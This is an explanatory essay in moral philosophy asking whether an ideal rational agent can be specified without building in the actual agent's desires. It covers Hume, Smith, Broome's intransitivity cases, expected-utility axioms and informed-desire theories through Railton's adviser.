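# Can an ideal rational and ethical agent be specified without building in the agent's own desires?

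## The question and the ideas it rests on

In moral philosophy, an ideal agent is an imagined agent with no failings by some stated standard, such as consistency, knowledge or impartiality. Many philosophers use ideal agents to explain what real people have reason to want and do. Roughly, a person should want what he or she would want, or would advise, without those failings. Philosophers disagree about which failings count. The proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) include having no relevant false beliefs, reasoning without error from the motivations one already has, and being perfectly virtuous. All of them face the difficulty that an ideal agent must have desires, which have to come from somewhere. If they come from the actual person, a bad person may have a bad ideal. If the philosopher supplies them, the ideal agent may only repeat the philosopher's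 own ethical opinions.

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, the philosopher Michael Smith (2013) describes a man who knowingly tortures a baby for fun. His desire for fun doesn't exclude fun had by torturing a baby, and it outweighs everything else he cares about. Fun may even be the only thing he wants for its own sake. The question is whether his ideal counterpart, the same man with complete knowledge and no errors in his reasoning, would still want to torture the baby.

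In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an account of reason on which the man could correct his reasoning and still want the same things. Smith adds that, on this account, the man might even be open to rational criticism if he *failed* to torture, since holding back would suggest that he had misread his evidence or reasoned badly about the means to his end.

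To see why anyone would accept this, it helps to distinguish final desires from instrumental ones. A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to what one finally desires, so it depends partly on a belief. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, gives the example of someone who finally desires more pleasure and less pain in the world, and who wants democratic government because he believes it brings this about. If he became convinced that it does not, his desire for democracy would lose its basis, but his final desire would remain. The torturer's desire to torture is also instrumental. It rests on a final desire for fun and a belief that torture will be fun, and in his case the belief is true.

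The word "reason" also has two meanings. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, which explains her action without counting in favour of it. Nobody doubts that the torturer has a motivating reason, but it is disputed whether he has a normative reason to stop. If he does, it seems that it must be categorical, a reason he has whatever he desires, because a hypothetical reason depends on a desire and he has none that stopping would serve.

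### Hume's argument

Hume attacked the old view of virtue as a victory of reason over passion, a term he used for a class of states that includes desires. He argued in part that reasoning only directs impulses people already have. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market; if he cared about neither, the sum would not move him to act. Because reasoning cannot produce an impulse, it cannot oppose one, and so Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

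The argument that bears on the torturer is a different one, about truth:

1. To be contrary to reason is to misrepresent: it is a disagreement between an idea, taken as a copy, and the thing it copies.
2. A final desire is not a copy of anything. Hume calls a passion an "original existence" and compares being angry with being thirsty, or being more than five foot high.
3. So a final desire cannot be contrary to reason.

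Hume thinks a desire can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person has chosen means that will not work. In both cases the fault lies in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he is convinced that it is not. Where there is no false judgement, there is nothing to correct. For Hume, this is as true of extreme selfishness, such as preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, as it is of extreme kindness, such as choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

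Step 2 is too strong as he wrote it. Being five foot high is not about anything, whereas anger is usually anger at somebody and a desire is always a desire for something. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, gives the modern version of the point, known as "direction of fit", which he takes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Mark Platts. Beliefs and desires both have contents, but they differ in what there is reason to change when those contents don't match the world. If a man believes that his glass holds gin when it holds gin mixed with petrol, he has grounds to change his belief, whereas if he wants gin and finds petrol in his glass, he has grounds to change what is in the glass. Step 2 therefore holds if it is amended to say that a desire has a content but does not purport to report how things are.

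Hume's list also leaves out a failing. Suppose someone wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, and has no desire to buy that painting. All his beliefs may be true and properly connected, yet something has gone wrong. Smith concludes, with Hume's Kantian critics, that at least one norm applies directly to desires, namely that we should want the means to what we want. He also sees that a follower of Hume can accept this norm while conceding almost nothing. The norm concerns only what to want given one's other desires, whereas a moral objection to the torturer is about what he should want whatever else he wants.

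The serious opposition is to step 1. As Smith reconstructs it, this step depends on a theory that a reason is always a consideration in favour of the truth of some proposition. Derek Parfit rejects that theory in *On What Matters* (2011). He holds that the notion of a reason is basic and can't be explained in other terms, and that facts about an event can give people reason to want it for its own sake. Smith answers that we can explain reasons for belief by their connection with truth and knowledge, and that the same explanation must apply to reasons for desire unless the word "reason" is ambiguous. This seems to weaken Parfit's position somewhat without refuting it. He could reply that truth explains which facts are reasons for belief, but not what it is for any fact to favour anything.

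The argument leads to the Humean view that reason corrects beliefs and the choice of means but sets no limit on what people may finally desire. Whether Hume held exactly this view is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports "heated debate" about what he meant by his claims on reason and passion and how he argued for them. The emotivists of the early twentieth century, who took basic moral judgements to express desires, drew from this view the conclusion that two people with opposed final desires have nothing to change their minds about. One of them would have to come to desire something else, and argument cannot bring that about. Smith reports that after the Second World War many philosophers found this impossible to believe, because it reduced the quarrel between the Allies and the Nazis over basic principles to a difference in what each side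 wanted.

### The ideal agent as a function

Ideal-agent theories are one way of trying to get more criticism out of reason than this. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, describes the ideal counterpart's desires and beliefs as "a function from" those of the actual agent, and the mathematical word fits. Let $D$ be the final desires of an actual agent and $B$ his or her beliefs. An idealisation $I$ is a procedure that turns these into the desires and beliefs of the ideal counterpart:

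$$I(D, B) = (D^*, B^*)$$

The theorist then derives the actual agent's reasons from $D^*$. The agent has a normative reason to do whatever would bring about what $D^*$ contains, given the means available in the agent's own situation. In Smith's version, the counterpart is an adviser, not a model to copy, so the agent's reasons depend on what the counterpart wants the actual, imperfect person to do.

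If $I$ only adds true beliefs and corrects means-end reasoning, as the Humean view recommends, the result is collapse ($D^* = D$), and the torturer's counterpart has the same final desires he does. Smith concludes that such a theory does not rule out that fun at the cost of torturing babies is good relative to this man.

In his 2024 article, Smith lets the Humean also require that the counterpart's final desires be suitably general and form a maximally unified and coherent set. $D^*$ can then differ from $D$. But he grants that people can have very different final desires without any visible failure of generality, coherence or unity, so $D^*$ still varies with $D$. The torturer is an awkward case for this amendment because, if fun is the only thing he finally desires, his desires are about as unified as anyone's could be.

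The answer therefore depends on how a desire gets into $D^*$. It can be an input, which the actual agent already had and the idealisation left unchanged. The theorist can stipulate it by writing it into $I$. Or the theorist can try to derive it by showing that anything that meets the stated standard must have that desire, whether or not anyone put it there.

A stipulated desire is easy to miss when it looks harmless. Satisfying what a person wants at one time may require frustrating what he will want later, and he may wreck his own future ability to act on his reasons. A Humean who wants ideal agents to act on their reasons reliably must therefore assume that their desires at different times harmonise. Smith points out that the obvious way to secure this is to give every ideal agent a final desire not to interfere with his own later pursuits. But by the Humean's own standard, an agent without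 that desire is not open to criticism, so the desire is there because the theorist needed it. Constitutivists, who hold that some norms or desires follow from what it is to be an agent, hope to derive such desires instead of stipulating them.

The function also leaves open whether an ideal agent's desires explain people's reasons or the other way round. Suppose two philosophers agree that a person has a reason to relieve a stranger's pain exactly when that person's ideal counterpart wants the pain relieved. A subjectivist holds that the reason exists *because* the counterpart wants this. On this view, people's own attitudes, actual or idealised, explain their reasons and what is good for them. An objectivist holds that some reasons come from features of the things themselves, such as what pain is like, and that an ideal agent wants the pain relieved because he or she responds to a reason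 that already exists.

Parfit is an objectivist of this sort. On his view, as Smith reports it, the nature of well-being gives everyone a reason to want more of it, no matter whose it is. The torturer therefore lacks a desire that he has reason to have, whatever his psychology. The drawback is that we can no longer use the ideal agent to discover what reasons there are, because we would already have to know them to say who counts as ideal.

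### Independence and non-circularity

One might reasonably ask two things of an ideal-agent theory. The first is independence, which means that the ideal agent's desires should not vary with what the actual agent happens to want. The case for independence comes from three claims that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets side by side, each attractive on its own. First, some actions are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire. Second, an action is wrong for someone only if they have a reason not to do it. Third, someone has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs. Suppose that refraining from ordering genocide would have served none of Hitler's desires. Then by the third claim he had no reason to refrain, so by the second the order was not wrong, and the first claim is false.

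Philosophers have tried giving up each of the three claims. Philippa Foot gave up the link between wrongness and reasons, and Gilbert Harman accepted that moral duties vary with the person. Anyone who keeps both of those claims and still explains reasons by idealised desires needs a function that gives the same answer for Hitler as for everyone else. Smith hoped in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that full information and the resolution of conflicts among desires would produce that agreement. According to the encyclopedia's summary, Richard Joyce replied that the desires a person ends up with depend on the desires he started with.

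Ideal counterparts can still differ in some of their desires under independence, so one may love chess and another gardening. The moral case requires that they all share some desires, those that bear on things like torture, and that these take priority when they conflict with the rest. Smith calls such desires dominant.

The other demand is non-circularity, which means that the theorist should describe the ideal agent without assuming which desires are ethically right. Otherwise the theory can become trivially true. Take the claim that if someone has a reason to do something, then she would want to do it if she wanted to do everything she has reason to do. This is undeniable, but it doesn't tell us what there is reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics make the same complaint about theories that define the ideal agent as virtuous, and perhaps about some that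 rely on "rational", depending on how much the theorist includes in the meaning of that word. Objectivists can accept this circularity because they don't claim to derive reasons from a description of the agent. Subjectivists do claim this, so circularity defeats their theory.

It is hard to satisfy both non-circularity and independence. Suppose a philosopher respects non-circularity by building her idealisation only from materials with no ethical content, such as true belief, sound inference and coherence among desires. These test the form of a set of desires, and a great many sets pass, including the torturer's. What the idealised agent wants still depends on what the actual person wanted, so independence fails. To remove the torturer's desire, she needs to test what it is a desire for. She could write in a concern about the suffering of others. Every idealised counterpart would then have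 that concern, whatever the actual person wanted, and independence would hold. But she would have to explain why she chose that concern over a delight in suffering. The natural answer is that the concern is right and the delight is wrong, which is what the ideal agent was supposed to establish.

Smith's 1994 book rested on the claim that ideal reasoners would all come to share the same final desires. Thirty years later, he concedes that he never managed to say who the ideal reasoners are without presupposing what they would desire, and he calls the book's attempt to vindicate morality a failure.

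The two demands may still be compatible. An argument would meet both if it started from ethically neutral premises about rationality or agency and showed that every ideal agent must have a desire with a definite content. But it would have to derive that content from purely formal premises, and Hume's three steps give us reason to doubt that it can.

### Rational ideals and ethical ideals

A rationally ideal agent has no failing of reason, while an ethically ideal agent wants and does what ethics requires. Smith takes up a remark of Judith Jarvis Thomson's that helps keep these two senses of "ideal" separate: some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals without getting caught, but one pebble is not better at being a pebble than another. Smith argues that "agent" is a kind like "toaster". Agents form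 beliefs and act on their desires, so a good agent is very good at knowing the world and getting what he finally desires in it. By that measure the torturer may be an excellent agent, as a thief may be an excellent burglar, but this doesn't settle whether what he does is good.

If the rational ideal and the ethical ideal differ, morality may require a person to act in a way for which he is open to rational criticism. Rationalists about morality find that intolerable, so they need the ideals to coincide. In *The Modal Conception of Ideal Rational Agents*, Smith (2020) affirms that ideal rational agents are ethically ideal and treats this as a claim that needs proof. He judges that Aristotle and Kant both argued for it unsuccessfully. His verdict on Kant is less firm than it sounds, because in 2024 he wrote that he believes Kant's conclusion, or something close to it, but does not understand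 the argument well enough to evaluate it.

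## What consistency alone requires of desires

An ideal agent's desires should at least be consistent with one another. John Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes two kinds of Humean by whether they accept this requirement. An extreme Humean believes that no preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about any single preference, but holds that a person cannot rationally have certain preferences together. On the moderate view, a man may rationally prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. But if he also prefers the scratch to a headache, then to be rational he must prefer the destruction of the world to the headache.

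Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes the moderate view precise. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes the standard theory as an account of ideal rationality. Its proponents set aside real people's cognitive limits and require only that a few formal conditions hold among an ideal agent's preferences.

### The axioms and the theorem

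The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known conditions in 1944. The rule of maximising expected utility was much older. Their contribution, according to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, was to base it on axioms about preferences over lotteries, meaning prospects that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. A common modern list has four axioms:

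1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, he prefers X to Z.
3. Independence: if he prefers X to Y, he also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to a gamble that gives Y with that same probability and Z otherwise.
4. Continuity: if he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some probability $p$ at which he is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise.

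Independence is the least obvious of these. Its rationale is that the two gambles have the same outcome if Z comes up, so only the comparison between X and Y should matter.

The representation theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when we can assign a number $u(x)$, a utility, to each outcome so that he always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

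Here $p_i$ is the probability that lottery $L$ yields outcome $x_i$. To find the utilities, we can assign 1 to his best outcome and 0 to his worst. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that he is indifferent between that outcome and some lottery over the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so the utilities are unique only up to scale and zero point. If $u$ represents the agent's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. For example, utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 represent the same preferences as 30, 22 and 10. We can therefore say that an outcome lies three fifths of the way from an agent's worst to his best, but the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that he wants it more than somebody else does. The economist John Harsanyi, who used expected utility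 in an argument about impartial choice, needed a further way to compare different people's utilities.

In the theorem, utility can only be a representation of preferences. The theorem assumes that an agent already has preferences over every lottery and gives a convenient description of them, so it does not determine which preferences the agent has. The word "utility" can also suggest the value of an outcome, which would explain why the agent prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* leaves room for this reading when it defines utility as the extent to which an outcome is "preferred, or preferable". Broome's *'Utility'* (1991) argues that this sort of ambiguity is very damaging and that the word should stand only for a representation of preferences.

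Suppose that one agent gives outcomes A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 1. Each can have B for certain, or a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. For the first agent the gamble has an expected utility of

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

which beats 0.6, so he takes the gamble. For the second it has an expected utility of

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$$

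which is less than 0.4, so he takes B. They agree about the probabilities and neither has made a mistake.

The second agent's utilities are 1 minus the first agent's, so he ranks every lottery over A, B and C in the opposite order. If any set of preferences satisfies the axioms, so does the set with every preference reversed. Suppose A is a world with little suffering and C a world with a great deal. For every consistent agent who wants less suffering, there is a possible agent, just as consistent, who wants more suffering just as strongly. No argument from these axioms alone could favour the first agent over the second.

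### Agents whose preferences are inconsistent

The axioms at least seem to rule out some agents. Take a man who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and who will pay a dollar to exchange anything for something he prefers. If he starts with X, he pays to exchange it for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, and ends up with what he started with, three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that preferences should be transitive. Ram Neta, in *Coherence*, gives the general idea that someone who violates a requirement of rationality escapes ruin only by good luck.

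Neta also distinguishes wide-scope requirements, which forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which one is mistaken. Transitivity is a wide-scope requirement. The man in the money pump can escape by reversing any one of his three preferences, and transitivity gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. So an idealisation that only makes people consistent leaves a consistent person's desires unchanged (this is collapse), and it does not determine a single ideal counterpart for an inconsistent person, because choosing among the repairs requires something beyond consistency.

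### Broome's argument about Maurice

Broome argues that the moderate Humean cannot require even this much of desires. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to violate transitivity, but Maurice can explain them. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would be a coward, and he dislikes that more than being frightened. Choosing Rome over mountaineering doesn't trouble him that way, because it seems cultured.

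This sounds reasonable, and the natural way to accommodate it is to say that we described his options too coarsely. Staying at home having turned down Rome ($H_R$) is one outcome, and staying at home having turned down mountaineering ($H_M$) is another. With $R$ for Rome, $M$ for mountaineering, and $\succ$ for "he prefers the first to the second", his preferences are

$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M$$

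and the cycle has gone. Nor is Maurice a freak case. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example of Amartya Sen's about a guest who may choose one of two pieces of fruit, leaving the other for his host. He takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness he takes the small apple over the big one. Nobody would call him irrational.

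But anyone can make the same move. Suppose we always describe what a person chooses partly by what he turned down. Then $H_R$ occurs only in the choice between home and Rome, and $H_M$ only in the choice between home and mountaineering. If we treat Rome and mountaineering in the same way, no outcome ever occurs in two different choices. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome Y is worse than X in one choice and better than Z in another, so no pattern of choices between pairs can ever violate it.

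Filipović illustrates the drawback with an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. His preferences look circular, but they are as transitive as Maurice's if "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" and "Fiat instead of Renault" are different outcomes.

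The money-pump argument doesn't help here, because it shows that a man has wasted his money only if he ends up with what he started with. If Maurice pays to switch from home to mountaineering, then to Rome, then back to home, he can say that he began at home having turned down mountaineering and ended at home having turned down Rome, so he has bought something he wanted. Filipović observes that money-pump arguments assume that the right objects of preference are ordinary exchangeable commodities, which is part of what is in dispute.

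So we need to disallow some redescriptions. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Equivalently, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like and require people to be indifferent between any two that have no justifier between them. Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home, but Herb presumably has none.

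But a Humean can't say this, because requiring Herb to be indifferent between two outcomes means that a particular preference would be irrational whatever else he prefers, and the moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". If she bars no redescriptions, her consistency requirements allow every pattern of choice and she might as well be an extreme Humean, but if she bars some, she has accepted that reason limits what people may want.

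Broome's positive proposal is less secure than his dilemma. He says a fact is a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović tests this with a version of Maurice who is not worried about cowardice. If this Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, it seems we must already know whether he may rationally treat staying home after refusing a climb as different from staying home otherwise, which is the question Broome's proposal was meant to settle. And if feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat does not.

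The limit would also do little to rule out the torturer with whom the problem of ideal agents began. Broome's principle concerns whether it is rational to have any preference between two outcomes, not which one to prefer. Whether a baby is in agony is surely a difference that can justify a preference, so the torturer could obey every requirement of indifference and still wrongly prefer the outcome in which the baby is in agony. Someone who knew which outcomes were good could object to that preference, but she would be relying on her knowledge of the good and not on consistency.

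### Letting the agent decide which differences count

An obvious Humean answer to Broome is that the agent's own desires settle when two outcomes are different. James Dreier gave this answer in 1996. As Mamou reports, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home *because* he cares about how the two are related. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed but doesn't care about the relation, his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, he may distinguish the two ways of staying at home, and transitivity then applies to the more finely distinguished outcomes.

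Maurice must then prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering, since he prefers $H_R$ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. This is a strange preference because he can never act on it. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, the outcome would be $H_M$, not $H_R$. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical, but he thinks Maurice can still find out whether he has this one by imagining a choice between home and the mountains in which staying home would not be cowardly.

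Mamou objects that someone with Maurice's pattern of choice can be rational without preferring $H_R$ to mountaineering. His counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She therefore divides going to Rome, rather than staying at home, into two outcomes, and she may well prefer skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer. This seems to show only that we must ask each agent which outcomes she divides. Mamou anticipates that Dreier could amend his test this way, and replies that people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational.

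Herb is the harder case. He can sincerely say that "Fiat instead of Renault" appeals to him more than Volkswagen does, and more than "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". He therefore has all the non-practical preferences that Dreier requires and passes the test, although his choices look as circular as before. Filipović thinks that any test based on the agent's own concerns will be too permissive for the same reason. Anyone whose ranking of Fiat depends on the alternatives usually has some reason for it, and if every such reason makes Fiat count as two different outcomes, the concerns that produced the cycle also remove it.

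Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently, arguing that decision theorists always assume that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Yet most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 will, to the certainty that 400 will die. The usual verdict is that people are inconsistent, because these are the same two options in different words. Mamou points out that this verdict depends on assuming that they care only about how many live and die. Likewise, Maurice is irrational if "home, Rome, mountaineering" mentions everything that matters to him, but if cowardice also matters to him,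 we have assessed the wrong problem. Deciding which description is correct requires a separate theory of representation, and neither decision theory nor moderate Humeanism is committed to a particular one.

He also considers whether a more flexible decision theory, due to Richard Jeffrey, would make the problem disappear. In Jeffrey's theory the objects of preference are propositions, and the desirability of staying at home ($H$) is an average over the ways it might turn out, with $C$ for looking like a coward:

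$$Des(H) = Des(H \,\&\, C)\,P(C \mid H) + Des(H \,\&\, \text{not-}C)\,P(\text{not-}C \mid H)$$

Home then has a single place in Maurice's ranking, somewhere between its cowardly and its innocent versions. But Maurice can reply that he never evaluated plain $H$, because when he knew that Rome was the only alternative, he was evaluating home without cowardice. Mamou thinks that if Maurice has misunderstood the offer, his mistake is one of interpretation, not rationality.

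These replies leave transitivity with some content despite Broome's dilemma, because a person can be wrong about what he cares about, or can fail to notice that he has no concern that would excuse a cycle. But the requirement is still weak. A record of someone's choices could never by itself show that he was irrational, since we would also need to know which differences mattered to him. If the differences that would excuse a cycle do matter to him, he is not irrational, however absurd it is to care about them. Mamou acknowledges that he has not shown that all consistent preferences are rationally acceptable before they are represented in the theory, so Broome's challenge could arise again there. On the Humean's answer, the ideal agent depends on the actual agent's desires in two ways, because those desires determine both what the outcomes are and how they are ranked.

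### Generality and unity

One might think that the axioms are too weak a form of coherence, and Smith's demand that final desires also be general and unified is stronger. Suppose a woman has one final desire that her brother's pain stop, another that her neighbour's stop, and so on for everyone she knows. A single desire that people not be in pain would account for all of these and extend to strangers. The axioms give her no reason to adopt this desire, but Smith's requirements might.

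Smith takes the idea from the way people reason about moral principles. We test our principles against our judgements about cases and revise both until they form a general and unified whole, a process called reflective equilibrium. Non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express desires and not beliefs, must therefore say that at least some desires are also subject to this demand for generality and unity. Smith rejects their view but thinks non-cognitivists are right about this.

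Parfit criticises the idea in *On What Matters*. Smith replies that at best Parfit has shown that *not all* final desires are subject to such pressure. That may be a fair reply if Smith needs only to show that desires are sometimes open to this kind of criticism, but it leaves him with a problem like Broome's. Some final desires probably are exempt, since it is hard to believe that a man should love his daughter only as an instance of a general love of daughters. To say which ones are exempt, we would need a view about which objects are worth caring about in their own right, and a formal requirement can't supply that.

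Generality also depends on how we describe things. "That everyone from my side of the river should prosper" is general in form. We can reject it as parochial only by saying that people shouldn't care which side of the river someone comes from, which again means deciding what people may want. Unity is also an unreliable guide, because the easiest way to have a unified set of desires is to care about very little.

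Richer notions of coherence can also cover the agent's beliefs about value. One of Neta's examples is a requirement not to desire something while disbelieving that it would be good. A torturer who thought that what he wanted was bad would violate this requirement. But like transitivity, it is wide-scope, so he could satisfy it either by giving up the desire or by coming to believe that torture for fun is good. Neta also denies that anyone can define coherence without using the notion of rationality, so coherence may not be as neutral a starting point as it appears. Smith still hopes to derive particular desires from coherence, but he now relies on a claim about what agents are.

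## Correcting the agent's own desires

People can get what they want without benefiting from it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want what would benefit them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although he would love it. Both people may have consistent desires. The problem is that they don't know what the marriage or the fruit would be like.

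Many subjectivists appeal to the desires a person would have if he were better informed. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, and moral considerations play no part, that one is better for him. Most of the later theories are also about what is good for a person, but Bernard Williams's is about reasons for action. The difference matters because a well-informed person may want to sacrifice his own good for somebody else's.

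### Sidgwick, Brandt and Lewis

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out an early version in *The Methods of Ethics*. He described a person's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to him and fully imagined what they would be like. The procedure starts with the person's present desires and his beliefs about his options, replaces those beliefs with a perfect forecast, and identifies his good as whatever he would then want most.

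Because the definition concerns what a person would want now, a man who cares little about his old age might foresee his future poverty in every detail and still prefer to spend everything this year. Sidgwick had doubts about the definition because it includes only facts about what people would want. He thought the idea of one's good also includes an implicit dictate of reason to pursue it.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) replaces Sidgwick's forecast with something closer to therapy. As Loeb (1995) explains, Brandt counts a desire as rational if and only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which is roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as he can, at times when they bear on what he wants. Nobody praises him, blames him or tells him what is worth having.

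Suppose a man grew up poor and has wanted to accumulate money for its own sake ever since. He has no false beliefs about money, so Hume would find nothing to correct. But if he reminds himself, every time he wants more, how much he already has and how little he enjoyed the last increase, the desire might fade. Brandt's procedure can therefore change a final desire by adding only facts, though these facts cause the change without logically implying that the man shouldn't want money. If another man's love of money survived the same reminders, Brandt would have to call it rational.

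David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, starts from a schematic definition on which values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Lewis requires a desire to desire because people can want things they don't value, as a drug addict may want his drug very much and wish that he didn't.

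It isn't obvious why the addict's wish not to want the drug should have more authority than his craving. Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* that a Humean has no grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. This seems right, since the wish is just another desire he happens to have. Lewis also has to say who "we" are, because two people might imagine the same thing equally fully and still differ about whether they want to want it.

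### Williams's deliberative route

Bernard Williams (1981) argues in *Internal and External Reasons* that an action's serving one of a person's desires is not enough to give him a reason to do it, because desires can rest on false beliefs. His example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he does, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol.

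Williams corrects this in two ways, depending on how we describe what the man wants. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, his desire depends on a false belief and gives him no reason. If he wants gin, there is nothing wrong with his desire, but he is mistaken in thinking that drinking this will satisfy it. Someone may also have a reason to do something without knowing it, if learning a certain fact would dispose him to do it because of something he already cares about.

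This last point helps with the problem of how much an ideal agent must know. Missing a single fact can lead anyone to choose badly, so we might require ideal agents to know all the relevant facts. But as Baker points out in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, if a theorist explains reasons by the ideal agent's choices, it is circular to define "relevant" as "bearing on what there is reason to do". Williams avoids this circularity by counting a fact as relevant if knowing it would dispose the person to act, given what already motivates him. Smith later made his ideal agents omniscient instead, which raises other difficulties.

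Full rationality in this sense is a stricter standard than ordinary good sense. Sobel (1999), in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?*, mentions someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm goes off, although there is no fire. She behaves rationally given her evidence, but fully rational deliberation would take into account that there was no fire.

Williams's procedure combines true beliefs with deliberation, which starts from what he calls the person's "subjective motivational set", or $S$. This set includes desires in the ordinary sense, as well as loyalties, emotional reactions, ways of evaluating things and long-term projects. None of these need be selfish. Besides looking for means to ends, someone deliberating might work out how to satisfy two desires by attending to one before the other, or decide which matters more when he can't satisfy both. If he wants an entertaining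 evening, he may have to decide what that would consist of.

Imagination can change $S$ itself. A man might support some development because he has never thought concretely about what it would be like, and lose his desire for it once he does. Imagination can also create new desires. Under this procedure, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing $S$ could motivate him to do it.

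Williams admits that this is vague. He thinks there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, so it may be unclear whether a new desire came from deliberation or from something else. His procedure is therefore not strictly a function, because two people who started with the same $S$ and deliberated equally well might finish with different desires. Williams regards the vagueness as an advantage of his theory, since it is often unclear what someone has reason to do.

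### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton's version is the most fully worked out. In Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, though he can't tell that he is dehydrated from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear liquids would help him quickly, though he would find them distasteful.

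Railton imagines giving an actual person, $A$, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances. He also removes any defect in $A$'s choice of means. This produces $A^+$, the ideal counterpart. Lonnie's counterpart knows about the dehydration, the milk, and how much Lonnie would dislike the alternatives. We don't ask the counterpart what he wants to drink. We ask what he would want Lonnie to want, and he would presumably want Lonnie to want clear liquids. In general:

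> $x$ is good for $A$ if and only if $A$'s ideal counterpart would want $A$, as $A$ actually is, to want or pursue $x$.

Railton informally describes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

Railton thinks this notion of a person's good can help explain what happens to people. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad recovers and Lonnie doesn't, although both did what they wanted. Railton's explanation is that Tad's desires were closer to what was good for him, whether through knowledge or luck. Tad's belief that his desires matched his good wouldn't explain the difference, because Lonnie might have believed the same about the milk.

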